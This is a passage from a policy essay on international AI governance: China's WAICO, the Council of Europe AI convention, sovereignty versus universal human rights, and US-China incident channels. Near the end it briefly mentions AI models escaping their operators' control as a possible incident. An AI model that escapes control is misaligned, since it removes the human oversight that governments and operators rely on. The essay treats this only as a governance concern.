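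The Council is much less likely to have the power to dictate a member's AI law. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce "legally binding principles and guidelines" without a further treaty, but he cites no article that gives it this power. International organisations have only the powers their members grant them, and states usually grant a power this large explicitly. In Article 25 of the UN Charter, for example, members agree to "accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions. Without a comparable clause, a Council vote on AI safety standards would be a recommendation. An outvoted government could ignore it, with some damage to its reputation.

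This reading also fits CCTV's assurance about constraints. Under it, WAICO preserves its members' sovereignty mainly by having little authority over them. Eighteen states could adopt a strict standard for testing advanced models, and the one member whose companies were building such models could decline to apply it.

### What members hope to gain

The argument for joining is more about access than rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), he called WAICO the "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. He said that a third of humanity is still offline and that developing countries receive very little of the investment in AI. He asked for open models that countries can adapt, affordable computing power, and training.

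His support for WAICO was more limited than his presence might suggest. When he said that every nation needs "a seat at the table", he was referring to the UN's own dialogue on AI governance. He also argued for universal rules, saying that human rights "must be protected" and that systems crossing borders "need standards that cross borders".

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, writes in the DigiChina forum that WAICO appeals to governments because many developing countries cannot afford the leading American models and do not want to take rules from institutions they had no part in building. WAICO's membership supports her explanation. SESEC describes the organization as a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which merged its work in July 2024 with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The partnership had 44 members at the time, and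 only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are also on SESEC's list of 37 WAICO members.

Xi said in his speech that over five years China will provide 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, open cooperation centres with six regional groupings including the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI system for weather warnings. The weather system could save lives in countries with few forecasters. The training is modest, since 5,000 places would give each of about 130 developing countries around eight a year if spread evenly. Xi offered this help to developing countries generally, so a government may not need to join WAICO to receive it.

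### Whose standards prevail

Critics expect China to gain more than its partners. Schaefer calls WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its chips, cloud services and models. She also says China's earlier technology governance organisations have not been especially successful. Western states have not joined WAICO, and Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she accepts that it is gaining ground.

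SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and it leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards. An equal vote gives less influence to a government without engineers who can assess a draft standard. China, Russia and Brazil have such engineers, but a small ministry may simply accept the draft. The training programmes could reduce this imbalance over time if they teach officials to evaluate AI systems as well as use them.

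Magliveras cites *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a May 2026 paper by A. Basu for the Carnegie Endowment, which suggests that China will also use WAICO's work to shape discussions at the United Nations. Thirty-eight countries are about a fifth of the General Assembly, and if they arrived with an agreed text, others would have to respond to it. European Union members also coordinate their positions, so the practice is not sinister in itself. It is more objectionable if Beijing writes the text and the other members only add their names.

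There is not yet enough evidence to settle this, because the Council has adopted no standards. Its first drafts will provide some, especially if China accepts amendments that inconvenience its own companies.

### India's absence

India, the other party to the 1954 agreement, is not on SESEC's list of members from early August 2026. The list does include Myanmar, the other early sponsor of the principles, and Indonesia, which hosted the Bandung Conference.

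India's absence weakens any claim that WAICO represents the countries that created the Five Principles, but it does not show that India has abandoned the principles, since a state can respect another's sovereignty without joining its organisations. India also needs the seat that WAICO offers less than most developing countries do. It was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and it hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its unresolved border dispute with China also gives it reason to be wary of building public services on Chinese technology.

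## The Council of Europe's AI convention and the dispute over universal rules

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature, the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. Unlike the Five Principles, which concern how governments treat one another, the convention concerns how AI affects people inside each country. States join only by consent, but all parties accept the same general standard, so the convention is a universal rule among them.

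### What a party must do at home

The Council of Europe (2024) treaty requires each party to keep AI consistent with its human rights obligations and to protect elections, courts and public debate from misuse of AI. If a city uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, for example, the government must ensure that a rejected applicant has enough information to contest the decision and an authority to complain to. It must also assess the system's risks, consider whether to ban uses that it finds incompatible with human rights, and give an independent body the power to oversee compliance.

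These duties are looser than they look. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention creates no new human rights and allows a party to rely on existing laws. Parties report on their progress within two years and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. The convention has no court or inspectorate of its own, and a party can leave with little more than three months' notice, compared with a year for WAICO.

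Private companies get lighter treatment than public authorities. A party must apply the convention to its own agencies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", but it can do so either by applying the convention's duties or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says may be voluntary. According to declarations in a Dutch government database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the duties to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that this lack of clarity is serious because private companies do so much of AI development.

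The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still comply with international human rights law. Opinio Juris calls this a "blanket exemption". Under the narrower reading in the explanatory report, the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and dual-use systems when their purpose is civilian. But each government makes the first judgement about what its security requires. Research on unreleased systems is also mostly exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

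The convention is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Other signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. As of 23 October, Overheid.nl recorded only one ratification, by the European Union in May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

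The convention's preamble calls for a "globally applicable legal framework", but a non-European state that did not help negotiate the text can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties. Any one of them could therefore keep China out. WAICO is easier to join, and Serbia, a Council of Europe member that has not signed the convention, has already done so.

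### Does non-interference protect censorship and surveillance?

Critics say that non-interference protects governments from the people best placed to criticise them. If newspapers are censored and courts obey the government, a journalist can do little about police who track her with facial recognition, and pressure from abroad may be the only pressure on her government. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, a region under heavy electronic surveillance, may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing called the report interference in its internal affairs. That October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against holding a debate on it.

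The critics also have a legal argument. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, advised that a matter is no longer purely domestic once a state has accepted international obligations about it. China has ratified UN treaties against torture and racial discrimination, so the other parties can question its compliance without interfering in its internal affairs. The argument is weaker for censorship and privacy because China signed the main treaty on those subjects, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1998 but has never ratified it.

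A human rights treaty with a court can also let victims bring claims themselves. Moscow police apparently used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces an older Council of Europe treaty, ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then the Council of Europe had expelled Russia, and the Russian parliament had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments, so the government would not honour the ruling.

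Defenders of non-interference reply that a few rich countries wrote the supposedly universal standards. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute, which cites China's position that a small number of developed countries must not dictate global AI rules. The convention's history partly supports the complaint. Eleven non-European states joined the negotiations, but none came from Africa, and Japan was the only one from East Asia. The Council of Europe admitted states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation. This is a reasonable way to draft a treaty, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence that those values are universal. Five of the eleven states were Latin American, however, so the negotiations were not limited to rich countries.

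The defenders also complain that powerful states apply the standards selectively. The convention's explanatory report condemns the misuse of AI "by some States for repressive purposes", while the convention exempts its parties' security services. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed American and British agencies collecting communications on a huge scale.

China also has a historical reason to be suspicious of universal rules. In the 19th century, foreign powers exempted their citizens from Chinese courts, partly on the grounds that Chinese law was uncivilised. Only strong states can impose their standards on others, so a weak state may reasonably value a rule against imposing standards more than the standards themselves.

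This is a good argument against coercion, but a much weaker one against criticism or against letting a citizen sue. Selective use of a standard is a reason to apply it more evenly. The European Court of Human Rights did so in 2021, when it ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. A government can accept both non-interference and outside scrutiny of its human rights record if non-interference forbids only coercion, but not on the broader reading that Chinese officials use.

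China also makes universal claims. The same institute cites China's position that development is a fundamental human right in the digital era. A government that demands help with computing power as a right accepts that some standards apply across borders, so the dispute is partly about which rights come first.

### A model released in one country and an attack in another

Non-interference is harder to defend when the damage crosses a border than when it mostly hurts a government's own people, as domestic surveillance does. Suppose a company in state A releases an AI model, as A's law permits, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A criminal gang then uses the model to break into hospital networks in state B and lock the records, forcing the hospitals to shut. What B can demand of A depends on which rule B invokes.

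| Rule | What B must show | What B can demand |
|---|---|---|
| The Five Principles | That A failed to respect its sovereignty | Talks and voluntary help |
| The Corfu Channel rule | That A knew of the harmful use of its territory and did not act | An end to that use, and compensation |
| A binding safety standard with inspection | That A let the company break the standard | Test records, an inspection, and a halt to the release |

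Under the Five Principles, B has a grievance but no clear claim against A, because A has not attacked B or meddled in its politics. B can ban the model at home, but that will not stop the gang. If B asks A to tighten its AI law, A can answer that the law is an internal affair. Under the 2023 Initiative, suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they serve, but this company may have no customers in B. B could reasonably argue that respect for its sovereignty must include respect for its hospitals, but the principles provide no forum for that argument.

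B has a stronger argument in international law. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court said a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. This duty follows from sovereignty itself, since a government that claims sole control of its territory has to answer for the dangers it knows about there. That makes it the best reply to the charge that sovereignty ignores cross-border harm.

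How far the rule helps B depends on where the gang runs the model. If it rents servers in A, B can tell A which ones. Once A knows, it must take reasonable steps to stop the attack, and B can demand compensation if it does nothing. But if the gang runs its own copy in a third country, only the release happened in A. B would have to show that A knew how dangerous the model was, perhaps because a government laboratory had tested it and watched it break into a hospital network. A could still reply that knowing a model might be misused is different from knowing about an attack, whereas in Albania's case the mines were already in the water.

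Evidence would also be hard to get. The court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where the proof was. But it ruled that the Royal Navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence. By the same reasoning, B could not send agents into the company's offices to copy its test results.

B might also have no court that can hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and neither China nor the United States accepts its general jurisdiction. Governments also disagree about whether the Corfu Channel duty binds them online. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a version of the duty for cyberspace, but only as a voluntary norm. Compensation can also be slow, as when Albania did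 not settle Britain's claim until the 1990s.

No AI treaty makes developers test models for hacking ability and withhold the weights of any model above an agreed limit, but suppose A and B had both joined one. B could ask for the test results before the release and request an inspection if it doubted them. After an attack, B would need to show only that A had let the company skip the test or release the weights of a model above the limit. B would not have to prove what A knew about the gang.

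States that guard their sovereignty have agreed to outside inspections before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China and the United States have both ratified, any party can request a short-notice inspection on another's territory. No party is known to have requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, which suggests that governments find the right awkward to use. Inspectors in an AI laboratory would also see trade secrets and possibly military secrets. A badly chosen limit on models could miss dangerous ones or block those that hospitals use to find their own weak points. Inspectors also cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

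Such a treaty could even leave B worse off. If the model had passed every test and the gang still shut the hospitals, A could cite the certificate in its defence.

The Council of Europe convention would give B less than a safety treaty would, even if both states were parties. It would require them to exchange information about significant risks "as appropriate", including risks that appear in research. B could therefore ask what A had learned about the model, but could not insist on seeing the laboratory.

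### Can governments cooperate without agreeing on values?

The United States and China have at least agreed on texts about AI at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The resolution says that states must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system and calls on them not to use systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, also without a vote. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that lets China object to export controls without naming them.

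Each government thus endorsed the other's preferred subject. This required little of either, because the resolutions are not binding and do not cover military AI. China did not change its censorship law after the March resolution, nor did the United States lift its chip controls after the one in July.

In August 2025, the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It is open to every UN member, and companies, researchers and campaign groups can take part. It is meant for comparing experience and looking for common ground, and it cannot make law.

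In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026), a vice dean at Tsinghua University, describes that month's discussions in Geneva. Xiao finds it understandable that countries regulate AI according to their own political systems, but warns that global governance cannot succeed "if every country builds an entirely separate rulebook". Xiao supports China's approach, which makes this a useful admission that sovereignty-based rules leave gaps in global governance.

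China and the United States, the two largest AI powers, disagree about the UN's role. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). A year earlier, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. His argument also rests on sovereignty, and Beijing could have made the same argument about human rights.

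Direct talks between the United States and China have moved faster. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed on a government dialogue about AI when Trump visited China in May 2026. They formally established it during Xi's visit to Washington in September and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

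They did this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, let alone on human rights. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", wording almost identical to that of the 2023 Initiative. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower written commitment in November 2024, affirming that humans should control any decision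 to use nuclear weapons.

An incident channel is a modest measure that rivals can agree on without resolving their ideological differences, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline in 1963. If an AI agent running on Chinese servers began to disable American hospitals, American officials could ask Beijing within minutes whether it was an attack or an accident. But the published wording does not oblige either side to report anything, and a government whose laboratory had lost control of a model might prefer not to reveal that the model existed. State B has no such channel with any other country.

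Values also affect what counts as an "incident", a term the two official statements do not define. American officials probably have in mind a cyberattack or a model that escapes its operators' control. Chinese officials might also want to report an American chatbot that they accuse of manipulating public opinion. The channel will work best if both sides report only events that each would consider a disaster.

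Governments could also cooperate subject by subject, as Turobov, Coyle and Harding propose in *Moving beyond competition*. They recommend five fields where cooperation could start without agreement on broad principles: agriculture, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity. Governments would keep control of sensitive technology, and success in the easier fields would build trust for harder ones. The researchers identified the fields by using ChatGPT and network analysis to trace common themes in 714 documents published by the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD up to March 2024.

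The idea is sensible, but those documents are weak evidence for it. They record what international organisations say, and organisations with different jobs can easily sound complementary. China belongs to neither NATO nor the OECD, which together supplied 508 of the documents. Cybersecurity is also an odd choice for a list meant to keep security worries low, because Turobov and colleagues themselves cite NATO's position that a cyberattack can trigger its mutual defence clause.

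The Chinese institute's list of areas for cooperation with the United States overlaps with theirs on climate and public health, but it also includes autonomous lethal weapons and AI that could help make biological weapons. Tackling these early could make sense, because the two countries' shared interest in survival may be stronger than their shared interest in crop yields. It would also require much more trust, since neither government could rely on the other's word.

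Even the easy fields raise questions about values. If Chinese and European hospitals pooled patient records to train a diagnostic model, they would have to decide whether the police in either place could see the records. They could settle that in a contract covering only those records, without first agreeing about privacy in general.
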